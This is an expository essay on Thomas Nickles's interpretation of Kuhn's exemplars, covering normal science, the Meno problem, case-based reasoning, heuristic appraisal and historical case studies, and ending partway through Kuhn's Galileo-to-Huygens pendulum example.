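# Thomas Nickles on Kuhn's exemplars: scientific reasoning from solved cases and models

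## Kuhn's solved problems and the place of rules in science

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) put the word "paradigm" into general use, and philosophers have mostly argued about its account of revolutions. Kuhn also held that, between revolutions, scientists solve new problems by modelling them on problems already solved, mostly without consulting general rules. The philosopher Thomas Nickles, of the University of Nevada, Reno, reads this as an early account of a way of reasoning that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later tried to build into computer programs. He thinks their experience supports Kuhn's account and also reveals gaps in it.

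Kuhn came to the idea through teaching. In 1947, when Kuhn was still a graduate student in physics, Harvard's president, James Conant, invited him to help prepare an undergraduate course that taught science through historical cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*. While working on the course, Kuhn couldn't make sense of Aristotle's writings on motion until he stopped reading them with Newton's categories in mind.

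### Normal science and its exemplars

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research based on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for further work. Newton's *Opticks* provided such a foundation for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Scientists doing normal science extend the accepted achievements without revising them.

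In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, the book's fourth chapter, Kuhn compared normal science to a jigsaw. Everyone who starts a jigsaw knows that it has a solution, but finding a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle in this sense, because there may be no cure. A puzzle also has limits on what counts as a solution. Eighteenth-century astronomers tried for decades to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws and failed. Some of them proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which Kuhn thought would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. The community kept the law, and in 1750 one of its members worked out how to apply it.

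"Paradigm" was Kuhn's word for what holds such a community together, and he used it too freely. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses. In his 1969 Postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a research community share, including beliefs, values and techniques. He renamed this the "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one part of that matrix, which he called an "exemplar". This is a concrete solved problem that the community accepts as a model for solving others. He thought the narrow sense was philosophically deeper and had caused most of the trouble with his critics.

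The clearest exemplars are the problems at the end of a chapter in a physics textbook. The chapter states Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). Students regularly report that they read such a chapter, understood it perfectly, and then could not do the problems. They can usually do the algebra, but they cannot set up the equation, because almost no problem calls for f = ma in exactly that form. For a falling stone, the force is the weight, mg, and the acceleration is the second derivative of the distance s, so the law becomes mg = m d²s/dt². For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, only the part of the weight that acts along the arc matters, and the law becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt², with a minus sign because the force pulls the bob back towards its lowest point. Two masses joined by springs need a pair of equations, each containing the position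 of the other mass. Kuhn called f = ma a "law-sketch" because it takes different forms in different situations, and the formula alone does not show which form a new situation needs.

Students usually get past the difficulty by seeing, alone or with a teacher's help, that the new problem is like one they have already solved. They then attach symbols to things in the same way as before. Kuhn thought this ability was the main thing students get from doing problems. He also found it in the history of mechanics, where Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of a jet of water by treating the water as a kind of pendulum.

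### The view that Kuhn opposed

On the view Kuhn was attacking, none of this matters much. The student learns the theory and some rules for applying it, and does the exercises for practice. A rule here means a general instruction or law, stated in words or symbols, that a person can apply without referring to any particular example. Philosophers since Bacon and Descartes had hoped to find rules of method for science as a whole. Many in the twentieth century pictured a scientific theory as a system of formal logic, tied to observation by "correspondence rules" that fix what each symbol stands for. Both fit well with an older idea about meaning, that to grasp a concept is to grasp a definition, a list of conditions met by everything the concept covers and by nothing else.

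Kuhn, in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), granted that a philosopher could write a set of correspondence rules to fit everything a community had done so far. His objection was that several different sets would fit. Take Ohm's law, I = V/R, which relates current, voltage and resistance. One philosopher defines resistance as voltage divided by current, and this makes the law true by definition. Another defines it as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for measuring resistance, and on that definition the law could turn out false. Now suppose that an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone has used before and finds the ratio of voltage to current drifting. By the bridge definition she has discovered a departure from Ohm's law. By the other she has discovered that resistance changes with voltage, and she will go looking for different things next. Both definitions fitted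 past practice equally well, so that practice can't show that the community held either one. (Two physicists with identical training might of course disagree about the drifting ratio too. The example tells against reading a philosopher's reconstruction back into scientists' minds, and it goes no further than that.)

*Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* describes many rules in science, from Newton's laws to commitments about which instruments to trust, though Kuhn sometimes used the word "rule" to mean little more than "preconception". He argued that paradigms come before rules. Scientists derive their rules from paradigms, and they can work from the paradigms directly where nobody has extracted any rules. Kuhn drew here on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there is no feature that all games and only games share. People call a new activity a game because it resembles, in one way or another,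 things they already call games. Kuhn suggested that the problems of a research tradition may be connected by the same kind of resemblance.

### Four reasons for putting paradigms first

The chapter after *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, "The Priority of Paradigms", has Kuhn's four reasons for thinking that science really works like this.

Kuhn began with the historian's experience. Anyone who studies a mature specialty can find its standard solved problems fairly easily in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. Its shared rules are harder to find. However the historian words them, some come out slightly too strong, and some members of the group would have rejected them. Scientists can agree that Newton or Maxwell permanently solved a group of problems while disagreeing about what makes the solution a good one. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that shared rules don't exist.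 Speakers of a language may well follow a grammar that they could not state, and a linguist's trouble in writing it down doesn't prove that it isn't there.

The second and most important reason is how scientists are educated. They never learn laws and concepts in the abstract. A new theory arrives together with applications, which go into the textbooks with it, and students learn what "force" and "mass" mean more by using them on problems than by reading definitions. This continues through the doctoral dissertation and into independent research. Kuhn saw little reason to believe that students unconsciously work out the rules along the way. He wrote that scientists talk well about the hypotheses behind a current piece of work but are hardly better than laymen at describing the bases of their own field. If they have absorbed abstract rules, the only sign of it is their good research, which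 can be explained without the rules. This argument shifts the burden of proof to those who think scientists learn such rules, but it doesn't refute them.

Kuhn also pointed out that scientists argue about rules before a field has any accepted solutions, and again when the accepted ones come under suspicion, as physicists did during the transition from Newtonian to quantum mechanics. In between, the arguments nearly stop. This could be because secure exemplars make rules unnecessary, or because everybody follows the same rules and has no occasion to mention them.

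The last reason concerns the size of revolutions. Explicit rules usually belong to a very broad group. All physical scientists, for example, learn the laws of quantum mechanics. But chemists learn them through one set of applications and solid-state physicists through another, so a change in one of those applications can overturn a single specialty without affecting its neighbours. Kuhn illustrated the effect of specialised training with a story about an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no because it has no molecular spectrum. A defender of rules could use the story just as well, since both men gave reasons for their answers and might simply have been applying different definitions.

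The four reasons are also not fully independent. Kuhn called the difficulty of finding rules a corollary of the point about education, and he called the timing of arguments about rules the converse of that point. So three of the four depend heavily on one claim about how scientists learn.

Kuhn thought that exemplars, or paradigms, guide later scientific work as precedents guide judges in common law. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, sets out the contrast Kuhn drew between this and learning grammar. A pupil who has learned *amo, amas, amat* can produce *laudo, laudas, laudat* mechanically, and either verb would have taught the pattern equally well. A judge, by contrast, has to work out what a precedent amounts to under conditions that the earlier court never faced, and the new decision adds to the old one without replacing it.

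Kindi thinks the contrast between exemplars and rules is misleading. On her reading, which draws heavily on Wittgenstein, exemplars set rules, and a community builds a tradition by following them. The disagreement is partly about what "rule" means. If a rule is whatever a community establishes by treating an example as its standard, then exemplars do provide rules, and Kuhn has no reason to object. He was denying that scientists need a different kind of rule, one that would still work if everyone forgot the examples.

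### Swans, geese and ducks

All this depends on the idea that people can see one problem as like another without being able to say how. Kuhn called what they have learned an acquired similarity relation, and in the 1974 essay he explained it with the example of a child at the zoo.

Johnny can already recognise birds. His father points at one and says that it is a swan. Johnny points at another and calls it a swan, but his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny identifies the next swan correctly, then calls a duck a goose. After a few more rounds, he sorts the birds as well as his father does. No one has given him a definition, and he may be unable to say what a swan is.

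Kuhn proposed that the afternoon had changed how Johnny's brain processes what he sees, so that the length and curve of the neck now stand out and other features recede. He was starting to model this on a computer. The machine receives each stimulus as a string of numbers and transforms it into a point in a space of many dimensions, where the distance between two points measures how alike the stimuli are. It learns by adjusting the transformations until the swans lie close together, separated from the geese and the ducks by a wide empty space. This works only if the stimuli can form clusters and somebody tells the machine at first which ones belong together.

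Kuhn tried several ways of drawing a line around each cluster and treating the line as a rule, but none gave Johnny any advantage over simply comparing a new bird with the ones he had already seen. If the line fits tightly around the swans Johnny has seen, the next swan may fall just outside it and belong to no class, although anyone can see that it is a swan. If the lines spread out until they fill the whole space, every possible bird gets a name, but Johnny loses the knowledge that no birds fall in the gap between swans and geese. Lines somewhere in the middle work better, but they may need redrawing when another swan changes the shape of the cluster.

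One could reply that measuring distances is itself a procedure, which a programmer has to write down. Kuhn could accept this, since he allowed in the Postscript that a full explanation in terms of brain mechanisms might be possible. He denied only that it would answer the question "Similar with respect to what?" The procedure also cannot work without the birds Johnny has already seen, so it is not a rule as defined above.

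The step from birds to physics is weaker. Nickles (2002), in *Normal Science*, finds it naive to suppose that a boy sorting waterfowl is doing the same kind of thing as a graduate student learning to tell "up" from "down" electron spin. Kuhn had partly conceded this. He chose the birds because scientific examples were too complicated, and he doubted that people acquire much of their knowledge with so little help from words.

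### Nickles's four texts, and alignment research

Nickles has written four texts on these questions. "Kuhn, Historical Philosophy of Science, and Case-Based Reasoning" (1998) connects Kuhn with case-based reasoning, an AI method in which a program retrieves stored problems with their solutions and adapts them to new ones. "Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory" (2000) turns to the psychology of schemas, which are general memory structures with slots for details. The chapter "Normal Science: From Logic to Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning", printed in 2002 and often cited as 2003, combines these two approaches and adds reasoning with models. It also presents normal science as Kuhn's answer to Plato's puzzle of how anyone can recognise an answer they do not already know. "Some Puzzles about Kuhn's Exemplars" (2012) returns to what exemplars are. In *Thomas Kuhn*, a review of the volume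 containing the 2002 chapter, Sankey (2003) suggested that such cognitive readings were perhaps the only line of research in philosophy of science that was really carrying Kuhn's work forward. He also called Nickles's chapter a clear case of a tendency to play down the role of method in choosing between theories.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It covers methods for training systems towards those intentions and for checking whether the training has worked. Researchers often solve a problem on a small or artificial system and hope to carry the solution over to a larger one. They therefore have a practical interest in whether a solved example can guide them where they have no general rule, and in how such guidance goes wrong.

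They also work in a young field, and Kuhn has long attracted people in young fields. Nickles recounts that practitioners of many sciences outside physics have taken *Structure* as a recipe for maturity, believing that routine problem-solving will follow once they agree on a paradigm. Kuhn disowned that use of the book. Nickles explains that the recipe fails because the phenomena have to fall into clusters that people can pick out, and somebody must first have solved a few basic problems. A community cannot solve those problems just by agreeing on a paradigm.

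## Nickles's argument that normal science reasons from cases

Nickles begins his 2002 chapter with Kuhn's claim that science is far more routine, and also far less methodical, than people had imagined. Kuhn thought that once a field has solved its basic problems, research in it becomes largely routine, even though nobody can write the routine down. This contradicts the usual assumption that routine work follows a method, and that research without a method must therefore depend on individual genius. Nickles names Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to propose bold theories and try hard to refute them, as a famous defender of the romantic view that research depends on genius.

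The two claims conflict only if a routine has to consist of rules, but it can also be a habit of treating new problems like old ones. Nickles sees a further advantage in this view, because stories about genius leave historians with nothing to explain. In the 1820s Sadi Carnot arrived at an early form of the second law of thermodynamics while still believing that heat was a fluid called caloric. Compared with other work on heat from those years, his result looks miraculous. Once Kuhn placed Carnot among the engineers of his day, it became much easier to see why he chose his problems and how he approached them.

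Nickles then argues, roughly, that since inquiry happens, investigators must have some way to recognise good problems and good answers before they have the answers. General rules don't give them a way to do this, but solved examples would. So it is reasonable to think that scientists work from solved examples, and research on reasoning with cases and models offers a way to understand how they could do it. The argument fails if something else would explain equally well how investigators recognise good problems and answers.

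### The Meno problem

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a puzzle that makes inquiry seem impossible. If you already know what you are looking for, there is nothing left to inquire into. If you don't know it, you could stumble on it and fail to recognise it.

Nickles puts the paradox from Plato's *Meno* at the centre of his chapter because working scientists meet a practical version of it all the time. A few of the hundreds of papers in recent volumes of *The Physical Review* will matter to the future of physics, and physicists have to guess now which ones. Similarly, the immune system has to recognise a seemingly unlimited variety of foreign molecules and tell them apart from the body's own, with very limited resources. The immunologist Niels Jerne noticed the parallel while walking through Copenhagen and used the *Meno* as a model for his own problem.

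Most philosophers who answer the puzzle reply that investigators already know the thing in one way and want to know it in another. Plato thought that people have implicit knowledge of mathematics, and of ideals such as justice, from before birth, and that learning is a kind of remembering. On his view, examples can only jog the memory, and the inquiry ends when the learner can state a universal definition, rule or proof.

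Nickles argues that Kuhn sketches an answer in the early chapters of *Structure*, though Kuhn never discussed his account in these terms. On Nickles's reading, this answer, like Plato's, offers a third option besides the dilemma's two, but it relies on solved problems rather than memories from before birth.

### How a solved problem helps with an unsolved one

A student who knows how a weight on a spring behaves can work out how fast a straight-sided block of wood bobs in a pond after a push, even if she has no formula for blocks. When she moves the weight a distance x from its resting place, the spring pulls it back with a force kx, where k is the spring's stiffness. So m d²x/dt² = −kx, and the weight oscillates with a period of 2π√(m/k). A block with cross-section A, pushed down by x, displaces an extra volume Ax of water, which adds an upward force of ρgAx, where ρ is the density of water.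 Its equation is m d²x/dt² = −ρgAx, which is the spring's equation with ρgA in place of k. If the resting block reaches a depth d below the surface, its mass is ρAd and its period is 2π√(d/g), or about 0.63 seconds for a block that sits ten centimetres deep.

This toy example shows everything Nickles thinks an exemplar does for a scientist. First, an exemplar helps her choose a problem. Training makes a few problems stand out, so a scientific community doesn't have to inspect every possible problem and reject most of them, a process Nickles considers inefficient and compares to Popper's method of eliminating hypotheses. The problems that stand out look doable, and their solutions would extend the paradigm. The most doable ones resemble exemplars the scientists already know. The student notices the block because something pushes it back in proportion to its displacement. She would leave a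 breaking wave alone because it has no such feature. Scientists also postpone questions that are clearly within their field when no exemplar indicates what a good answer would look like. Occasionally they give up on a question they had thought genuine, as Newtonian physicists did with the question of what gravity is, and this does little immediate damage to the paradigm.

She also knew from the spring what form the answer would take. She was looking for a period, expressed in quantities she could measure, and could tell when she had one. This deals with the second horn of the dilemma, the worry about failing to recognise the answer. Exemplars set the goals and standards of a specialty in this way, by being good solutions for others to emulate. Kuhn observed that in some normal research, such as measuring a wavelength, scientists know everything about the result in advance except its finest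 detail. She also did not have to solve the block's equation, because somebody had already solved the spring's. Nickles insists that exemplars contain the main computational resources for the new problem as well as a picture of it.

If she had all this beforehand, the first horn seems to apply instead, since she apparently knew the answer already. Nickles replies that she knew it only implicitly. She had all the necessary resources and would quickly recognise a correct solution, but making it explicit can still be very hard. A solution also usually leaves something unsolved. A real block bobs a little more slowly than 2π√(d/g) because it drags some water along with it, and working out how much is another puzzle.

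### Do the exemplars cover the field?

Kuhn claimed that a mature paradigm guarantees a solution to every legitimate problem. Nickles prefers to read this as saying that a mature field has at least one exemplar for every major type of problem its members expect at the current stage. He finds a weaker reading, that scientists only pick problems they have the tools for, true but rather uninteresting. He writes that a mature field's exemplars "span" the space of problems, a term from algebra. A set of vectors spans a space if combining them can reach every point in it. For example, a step east and a step north span a flat plane, because some number of each (including fractions and backward steps) leads to any point. Similarly, scientists expect every acceptable solution to be some combination of existing exemplars, applied by standard practices. Solving the current problems produces more refined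 exemplars, which should suffice for the next stage.

The comparison is helpful, partly because of where it breaks down. A mathematician can prove that two steps span the plane because she has defined the plane and the way of combining steps in advance. Physicists have no complete list of their future problems and no fixed operation for combining old solutions, so their confidence that the exemplars cover the field could turn out to be wrong. Nickles words the claim in terms of what scientists expect and believe, so he may not disagree. Algebra also illustrates how such confidence could fail, since no combination of steps east and north will take anyone upward. But people inside a field can't easily tell a problem beyond the reach of their exemplars from one that needs a cleverer combination. Astronomers faced this difficulty when they failed for decades to derive the moon's motion from Newton's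 laws, though the resources they already had turned out to be enough.

Whether the bet is reasonable depends on what supports it. Schindler, in *Normal Science: not uncritical or dogmatic*, argues that the commitment Kuhn described is epistemically justified, meaning that a community trusts its exemplars for good reason. Many readers, including friendly ones, have taken Kuhn to mean that scientists hold a paradigm dogmatically, but Schindler finds no evidence for this in Kuhn's text.

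Nickles argues that exemplars help solve the problem of inquiry together with other parts of Kuhn's disciplinary matrix, namely general formulas, shared values and a picture of what the world is made of. The world picture matters because a method works only in a suitable world. Nickles points out that a crowbar would be useless if the world were made of tomato soup.

### Judging what is worth pursuing

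A scientist who chooses a problem is making a judgement about the future, which Nickles calls heuristic appraisal. In a project that the National Science Foundation funded from 1988 to 1990, he defined it as evaluating the promise and expected fertility of a theory, research programme, proposal, instrument or technique. This includes judging whether it can overcome difficulties that block progress and whether it will raise interesting new questions. Nickles (2015), in *Heuristic Appraisal at the Frontier of Research*, contrasts it with confirmational appraisal, which concerns how well existing data support a theory already worked out. The two appraisals can differ, as when researchers leave a field because they think its theories are true and nothing interesting is left to do.

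Nickles thinks Kuhn gave essentially the same answer to this problem as to the Meno problem. Scientists recognise a promising problem, before solving it, by its likeness to problems that have already proved fruitful. This is also why Kuhn largely gave up the traditional separation between discovering an idea, which philosophers had left to psychology, and justifying it, which they had kept for themselves. An exemplar both guides the search and sets the standard for the result. Nickles (2009) argued in *Life at the frontier* that judgements of promise do not fit neatly on either side of that separation.

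In the grant project, Nickles complained that philosophers had largely ignored the topic. They have since proposed several criteria for what they now call pursuit-worthiness. *Rationally warranted promise* lists among them the rate at which an idea solves problems, its empirical fertility and its potential coherence. A person could in principle apply these criteria to any idea in any field. A Kuhnian scientist has no such list and instead asks whether the problem looks like something she knows how to solve. Nickles gives no evidence on how often such a resemblance is a good guide.

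Judging promise by likeness to past successes is also conservative, because it favours more of the same. Nickles attacks something close to this in the 2015 chapter. He argues that agencies calling for transformative research tend to fund normal research instead, because reviewers use criteria that suit finished work and penalise proposals that conflict with current orthodoxy. He wants them to give more weight to promise, even where an idea challenges accepted knowledge. He also declines to commit to Kuhn's sharp distinction between normal and extraordinary science. So exemplars can explain how scientists appraise problems in the settled parts of a field, but they can't explain all heuristic appraisal, and Nickles's later work doesn't treat them as if they could.

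### What a written solution leaves out

Kuhn disagrees with Plato about where inquiry ends. On the traditional view, implicit knowledge has to become fully explicit in words or symbols, usually as something like a rule. Kuhn thought that scientific knowledge starts in concrete cases and stays tied to them even after scientists have written it down. Neither a complete mathematical solution nor the methods section of an experimental paper expresses everything the expert knows.

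The bobbing block shows what he had in mind. Someone who has only memorised the explicit result, 2π√(d/g), can answer the question for any straight-sided block, but won't know how to find the period of water sloshing back and forth in a U-shaped tube. Someone who has worked through the block problem can use it as a model for the tube. They will look for whatever pulls the water back, find that this force grows in proportion to the displacement, and get the period in a couple of lines.

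Nickles divides the Meno problem into three parts. People have to recognise something new and relevant, pass expertise from one person or community to another, and convert expertise from skill into text or from text into skill. Kuhn's physics students, who understood the chapter but could not do the problems, had trouble converting text into skill. Philosophers had mostly worried about converting skill into text.

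Experts know more than they write, but what they leave out need not take the form of cases. It might consist of manual and mental skills with no stored examples in them. Nickles thinks Kuhn's "exemplars" are often better read as idealised skills than as anything like mental pictures of solved problems, which makes the word "case" in his argument looser than it first appears.

### From exemplars to cases and models

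Nickles then goes beyond Kuhn's own materials and observes that case-based reasoning in AI looks very much like what Kuhn described. A case-based program modifies a similar existing solution instead of generating a hypothesis from first principles, so every new solution derives from earlier ones. This would explain why historians of science and technology keep finding families of related problems and solutions, which rule-based accounts give no reason to expect. When critics accused Kuhn of making science irrational, he protested that he was describing a different kind of reasoning, and the resemblance to case-based reasoning makes this easier to believe. As evidence that the method is workable, Nickles relies on the difficulties AI researchers had when they tried to build problem-solvers out of rules.

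Nickles treats model-based reasoning as a close relative of case-based reasoning. A person reasons with a model when she builds a representation of a system, in her head or outside it, and manipulates it to find out what the system would do. She may do this without words. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Nickles discusses, regards a scientific theory as roughly a collection of such models. One is the "simple harmonic oscillator", an idealised system that is true by definition. A physicist uses it by asserting that some real vibration, such as the block's, is close enough to it. Nickles admits that Giere's account doesn't quite fit Kuhn's, because Giere's models are systems and Kuhn's exemplars are problems with their solutions. He sees no conflict so long as the cases are models of this sort and people carry internal versions of them. Reasoning from cases does depend more on past experience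 than reasoning with models. Nickles says people can think, "at least badly", about things they have never even approximately met, but in normal science this rarely matters.

Nickles limits himself to the early Kuhn, up to the essays of the 1970s, and acknowledges that he has often gone beyond what Kuhn wrote. The earlier *Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory* (Nickles, 2000) is just as careful, suggesting that work on cases and schemas may point toward a more computational version of Kuhn's ideas. Nickles also doubts that human thought works like existing case-based programs. Human memory doesn't seem to store huge numbers of separate records, and an expert who can reconstruct a textbook example at will has little reason to keep it. He grants that critics may find rules hidden in the mechanisms that file and retrieve cases, though he thinks the cases remain primary.

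The largest gap in Nickles's account of reasoning in normal science is that it gives no mechanism for the most important step, adapting an old case to a new one. This is the hard part of case-based reasoning, and a program would need something like Kuhn's acquired similarity relation to do it well. Nickles says that designing such a program is difficult and that nobody understands, at a computational level, how people adapt cases either. Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, names Nickles among several philosophers who have taken up this side of Kuhn's work, and thinks Kuhn's psychological proposals deserve a more positive verdict than they first received.

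### Where the first cases come from

Nickles himself raises the objection that if every solution adapts an earlier one, the first solutions need some other explanation. A case-based system can't use case-based reasoning to assemble its first set of cases, or to construct the measure of similarity it uses to retrieve them. In science, the same problem could lead to an endless regress.

His reply extends Kuhn's treatment of Carnot. When work doesn't seem to fit the tradition around it, the reply suggests that historians look for another tradition where it does fit, and then study how the two met. New traditions arise when old ones divide, branch or cross. Galileo's work on projectiles and the pendulum seemed to have come out of nowhere until Pierre Duhem and other historians uncovered the rich medieval and Renaissance traditions he had drawn on. Nickles concludes that the reply "does not seem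 to be purely question begging" and that the matter needs much more study.

The reply deals better with the regress than with the question of where the measure of similarity comes from. A regress does no harm if the earlier links can be less and less like science, going back through crafts and everyday skills, much as a species can have ancestors that belonged to another species. According to Nickles, Kuhn expected scientific traditions to look like Darwinian family trees, except that traditions can cross. But Darwin explained how species descend from one another, not how the first living thing arose, and the reply similarly leaves the first measure of similarity unexplained. Kuhn's condition that phenomena fall into clusters helps a little, because nature then limits what people find similar without dictating it. That might be enough for sorting swans and geese, but it is hard to see how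 it would lead anyone to the likeness between a spring and a block of wood.

The advice to keep looking for another tradition also carries a risk, because a patient historian with enough traditions to choose from can probably find ancestors for almost anything. The cases of Carnot and Galileo are persuasive because of their detail, which a reader has to judge case by case.

If the reply is right, though, it gives a further reason why no community can create normal science at will, because established practices have to grow out of earlier ones. Nickles reads Kuhn as rejecting the Enlightenment hope that people could replace tradition with a rationally planned enterprise. The communities that sustain normal science are also unusual. Nickles likens them to medieval guilds, with standard training for novices, something close to apprenticeship at the advanced stages, and professors and journal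 editors who control admission. They expect commitment, and members who criticise the shared assumptions too freely risk their careers.

### Research without a paradigm

Nickles admits that this leaves scientists in trouble when they have no agreed exemplars. Before a field has a paradigm, and again in a crisis, it becomes very difficult to recognise good work, pass on expertise and turn it into usable form. Kuhn's more radical remarks about revolutions make it unclear how inquiry could continue at all. Nickles imagines a quantum mechanics textbook falling at the feet of Aristotle, who could have had no idea what to do with it. Kuhn's opponents had sensed the difficulty in both normal and revolutionary science. Popper's followers feared that normal science was no longer real inquiry, because scientists were looking for what they more or less had already. Other critics complained that revolutionary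 science, as Kuhn described it, would produce work that nobody could recognise.

Kuhn struggled with this problem to the end of his life. In the 1969 Postscript he allowed that rival camps may share enough exemplars and values to communicate to some extent, and he had already written in *Structure* that revolutions grow out of normal science. Nickles would go further and let exemplars themselves change during normal science, so that less scientific change has to happen through revolutions. Both proposals make the problem smaller, but neither explains how a researcher should proceed when she has nothing to go on.

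Real researchers sometimes work in something like this condition. Richard Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* describes the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who began in 1927 to map where the nucleic acids occur in cells and embryos. Brachet had almost no theory to guide him, and the orthodox view was that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals. A purified enzyme that destroys RNA but not DNA became available in 1938, and by 1940 Brachet had worked out how to use it to stain the two separately in successive slices of tissue. He saw that in many embryos the RNA declined as the DNA increased, and reasonably but wrongly supposed that cells make DNA out of RNA. By 1952, when the structure of DNA was still unknown, he had strong evidence that DNA stays in the nucleus, that most RNA lies outside it, and that a cell needs plenty of RNA to make much protein.

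Burian calls this exploratory experimentation, and he thinks it doesn't fit the usual accounts of science, in which experiments test, suggest or choose between hypotheses. It also complicates Nickles's picture. Brachet had precedents for staining tissue, but he had no exemplar for the distribution of nucleic acids to show him what a good answer would look like. The spring and block examples provided both a method and a model of a good answer. Brachet's work suggests that scientists can make a lot of progress with technique alone, though they make some mistakes along the way.

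### Historical cases as exemplars of method

Kuhn inspired many philosophers to study science through historical episodes. Most were unwilling to give up general rules of method and tended to support them with a handful of cases chosen more or less at will. Nickles proposes that if physicists can learn from solved problems without extracting rules, students of method can learn from well-chosen episodes in the same way. A historical case would then work as a precedent and would not have to prove a generalisation.

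Nickles warns that a follower of Popper could then put Newton and Einstein in one group and Marx, Freud and Adler in another, and claim that these cases are all the methodology anyone needs. So there would have to be controls on how people select cases and how far they extend them, and many cases would be useful in only one discipline. The origins problem also returns, since somebody has to choose the first set of cases.

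The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, doubted that case studies are of any use to philosophy. If a philosopher picks a case because it illustrates her claim, he argued, she may have manipulated the history to fit. If she starts from the case, she cannot reasonably generalise from it, or even from three cases. He also thought that nobody has criteria for what counts as a case. A historian trying to understand Galileo could look at the Medici court, the tradition of Archimedes, the Counter-Reformation or Galileo's struggle to support his family. Pitt listed sixteen such contexts and could have listed more. Concepts such as observation also change over time. Galileo looked at Jupiter's moons through a telescope, while a modern "observation" of one of them may involve a space probe, encoded signals and several computer programs. Pitt suggested following a whole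 set of scientific concerns from its origin to its end, but was unsure that even this would help.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Nickles. A precedent doesn't have to be a representative sample, any more than the spring has to be a typical mechanical system, and Pitt's verdict that good case studies are "at best heuristics" is close to Nickles's own view of their use. The worry about manipulation is harder to answer. Textbooks tidy up physical exemplars too, but a student who applies one to a block of wood gets a number she can check with a stopwatch. There is no such check on a tidied story about how Galileo reasoned, so someone could follow it for years without finding out that it was wrong.

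Burian replied to Pitt that the dilemma is a problem only for those who expect a universal scientific method. He recommends working up from the science, using groups of cases that either follow one problem over time or compare how different laboratories or disciplines approached it. This work yields fallible standards that are local or regional.

One of his examples is the collaboration of François Jacob and Jacques Monod on how bacteria control production of an enzyme for digesting milk sugar. Monod believed that other substances in the cell could not act directly on DNA. Jacob believed that they could. Jacob had techniques for moving known genes from one strain of bacteria into another, and Monod had fine control over the enzyme. Together they found that a newly arrived gene began working at full speed within seconds, and that after about an hour something in the cell shut it down, which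 settled the matter in Jacob's favour. Burian draws from this the advice that people with conflicting assumptions should look for tools that pin down the same entity very precisely. He doesn't think the advice can be turned into a general recipe, because it depended on local knowledge. Only about one strain in 400 had both of the properties that the experiments required. (He also counts the episode against Kuhn, since the two men reached agreement in spite of a fundamental difference in theory.)

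Burian concedes that his approach still risks biased samples and hasty conclusions, and says that nobody can escape those risks. Bolinska and Martin (2019), in *Negotiating History*, add that scientists face the same risks with their data. They call a case "canonical" for a given philosophical purpose if the features relevant to that purpose give a reasonably complete causal account of how the episode turned out. This test could serve as one of the controls Nickles asked for. One of their two main examples is Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919, traditionally remembered as a clean test of Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. In 1980 two philosophers concluded that Eddington and his collaborator had reached their result by throwing out a good part of the data. If so, anyone who had taken the expedition as a model of testing theories had been learning from an inaccurate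 account of it.

Burian's regional standards also fit a difficulty Nickles found in his own proposal. Exemplars work only for people with the right training, and perhaps no one has the training to judge science in general. A bacterial geneticist can learn from Jacob and Monod because she knows what their strains could do. A policy maker who must choose between fields has no such background, and Nickles can only advise her to take concrete historical examples more seriously than general rules. She is also the reader least able to notice when someone has left out parts of an example to make it fit.

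## From rolling balls to a jet of water: Kuhn's own example of an extended solution

In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn worked through one historical example of solving problems from exemplars. In a single paragraph without equations, he moved from a ball on a slope to a solid pendulum and then to water leaving a tank. The books behind the example are Galileo's 1638 work on falling bodies, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens's 1673 book on pendulum clocks, and the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's *Hydrodynamica* of 1738. The case is a hard test for Kuhn because the same law applies to all three problems.

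### The ball and the pendulum bob

Kuhn began with Galileo's finding that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope to its starting height, however steep the second slope is. In modern notation (Galileo used proportions), a body sliding without friction down a slope at angle α accelerates at g sin α over a length h/sin α, where h is the vertical drop and g is the acceleration of free fall. Its speed v at the bottom satisfies v² = 2(g sin α)(h/sin α) = 2gh, so the angle cancels out. The same calculation for the second slope gives a climb of v²/2g, which is h again. A rolling ball moves more slowly than this because it also spins, but it still regains its height if it loses no energy to friction.

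According to Kuhn, Galileo learned to see the rolling ball as like a pendulum with all its weight at one point. A string replaces the slope, and the bob moves along an arc, which is much like a chain of very short slopes. Since steepness makes no difference to the final speed, the bob should regain its height too. In his book, however, Galileo used the comparison the other way round. He introduced the claim about slopes as an assumption and supported it with a pendulum whose string catches on a nail at the bottom of the swing. The bob then follows a tighter arc but still rises to its original height.

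### The rod

A solid pendulum is harder to analyze because its parts interfere with each other. Short pendulums swing faster than long ones, so if the parts of a rod could swing freely, those near the pivot would run ahead and those near the tip would lag behind. Huygens wanted to find the length of the simple pendulum (a small weight on a thread) that swings in time with the rod.

Huygens imagined the rod as a row of small weights whose bonds could all break at any moment of the swing. Each weight would then move upwards at the speed it already had and rise as high as it could. His principle was that their common centre of gravity rises exactly as far as it had fallen.

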